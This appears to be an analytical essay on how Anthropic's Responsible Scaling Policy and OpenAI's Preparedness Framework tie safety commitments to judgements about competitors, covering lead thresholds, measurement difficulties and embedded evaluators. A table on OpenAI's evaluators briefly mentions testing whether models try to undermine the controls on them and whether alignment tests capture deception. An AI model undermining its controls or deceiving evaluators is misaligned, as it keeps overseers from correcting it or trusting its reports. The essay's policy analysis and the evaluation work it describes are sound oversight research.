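Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out the safety and security measures required at each capability level. They also included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

The lead clause is the most important of these, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps it. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends early if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

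"Highly capable" refers to automating AI research. A company's models meet the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also meet it if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods normally produce a ninefold gain in a year. At double the pace, two years of progress would take one year, so the annual gain would be 81-fold.

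The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out two further commitments. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay its models until it does. If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

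OpenAI's clause dates from the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. It says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

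| | Anthropic: clearly ahead | Anthropic: competitors are careful | OpenAI: competitor is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must know | whether any competitor will soon have a highly capable model | how safe all such competitors are | what a competitor released, and with what safeguards |
| Who judges | Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | the same | OpenAI |
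| Standard of evidence | "clear evidence" | "strong evidence" | rigorous confirmation |
| What it publishes | a risk report every three to six months, with redactions | the same | an acknowledgement that it has adjusted its requirements |
| What happens if it is unsure | no duty to delay | no duty to match | requirements stay in place |

The most important difference, in the last row, is that OpenAI has to establish something about a competitor before it relaxes its commitments, while Anthropic has to establish something before it is bound. Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a commitment applies. Under the lead clause, Anthropic may go ahead because it can't rule out a close competitor, whereas the companies in the previous section added safeguards because they couldn't rule out danger in their own models.

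OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, because a release is public. But its condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a dangerous model is on the market, each later company can often say truthfully that its own model adds little risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

Anthropic's policy does not separately require it to publish a finding that it lacks a clear lead, although that finding is enough to lift its duty to delay. The policy does require Anthropic to publish a comparison with competitors if it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that others are dangerous too. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

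### Can anyone measure a lead?

Public rankings suggest that leads are short. Epoch AI finds that the lead on its index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change two to four times between consecutive Anthropic risk reports. A company ahead on such a ranking would have little reason to call its lead significant.

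But the ranking covers only released models, while the lead clause concerns models that a competitor will "soon" develop. In July 2026, for example, a ranking could include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but not the more dangerous Astra, which was still unreleased. The ranking could therefore overstate a company's lead, or hide a lead it had built with its own unreleased models.

The ranking also doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up a company's research, which largely determines whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has trouble measuring this speed-up even for itself. Its August risk report put the figure at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the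 researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not. If people with inside access can't settle whether a company has crossed the threshold, a competitor has almost no chance of doing so.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say when they will arrive. If one of them is imminent, the duty to delay now depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

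Anthropic's competitors have the same difficulty with it. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff before concluding in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on forecasts for future models, which a competitor would most need to judge a lead. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That worry is reasonable, and it means that a company can have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, for hiding the facts on which other companies' safety commitments depend.

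### How everyone can relax at once

Overestimating a competitor weakens a company's own limits. If Anthropic is a year ahead but believes a competitor is only two months behind, the lead clause does not apply and Anthropic can proceed. Underestimating a competitor may make Anthropic delay when it has no real lead. A high estimate therefore benefits Anthropic commercially, as high estimates of Soviet missiles benefited the US Air Force, and Anthropic makes the estimate itself. However, a company preparing to sell shares also has some reason to tell investors that it is ahead, which may limit how far it can exaggerate the competition.

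The mistakes can reinforce each other. Suppose three companies are level, but each believes the others are three months ahead. Each drops three months of safety testing to catch up. The cuts leave them level, as they were before. Each may also take the others' faster releases as proof that it was right to hurry. This resembles the two-sided missile build-up described earlier, except that the companies cut safety testing.

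None of these companies has a lead, so the lead clause would not restrain any of them even if they had better information. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors suits a tie better, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of four competitors was careful, and the four judgements were independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all four were. One secretive company could be enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, even if that company was careful.

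### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic defends these conditions by arguing that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If the others carry on, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

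The strength of this defence depends on the size of the lead. As an invented example, suppose that the first company to build a highly capable model creates some risk of catastrophe. The risk is 2% if a careful company is first without pausing, 1% if it pauses and is still first, and 6% if a careless company is first. If the careful company doesn't pause, the careless company has a 30% chance of being first, so the total risk is 3.2%.

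| Chance that the careless company is first, if the careful one pauses | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 3.0% |
| 44% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 3.5% |

A pause reduces the risk as long as the careless company's chance stays below 44%. Anthropic is therefore right that the answer depends on competitors, and that an unconditional promise to pause could do harm. But the example does not support waiting for clear evidence of a lead before pausing. At a 40% chance, a pause would still help, yet the clause would not require it, because nobody could claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model.

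Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Version 3.1 of its policy made this explicit, and says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases the commitments do not cover. Outsiders can't hold it to that as they could to a commitment. The defence also depends on judging who is careless, and most companies probably think they are the careful one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

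On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both have since started, on different terms.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced the arrangement on 15 October, also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as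 evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on later models |
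| METR | alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

These projects are narrower than METR's work at Anthropic. OpenAI says it gives assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds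 Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to judge how much its findings cover.

Evaluators could help most with the commitment to match careful competitors. If METR or Apollo publishes a credible account of OpenAI's safeguards, Anthropic gains some of the strong evidence it needs without learning how OpenAI trains its models. Measuring a lead is harder because it requires comparing the companies' unreleased models. METR is the only evaluator named at both companies, but its team at Anthropic works in isolation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also generally withholds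 the design of its models, because evaluators may work for other companies too. These precautions protect trade secrets but also prevent evaluators from comparing the companies' models.

An evaluator might solve this by collecting each company's forecast of when it will pass the research threshold, then telling each only whether it is more than, say, six months ahead. The leader could then have the clear evidence its policy requires. But a company that was behind would gain by submitting a falsely slow forecast, since the leader might then pause and let it catch up. The evaluator would therefore need enough access to check the forecasts, and every serious competitor, including those in China, would have to take part. An accurate answer could also show that the race was close, which would release the leader from its duty to delay.

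A common rule would make each company's estimate of its rivals' capabilities matter less. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its safety recommendations would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company subject to such a limit would have to slow down whether or not it was ahead. American companies that believed foreign developers were close behind could still argue that the limit was too strict, so the government would have to make the estimate that each company now makes for itself.
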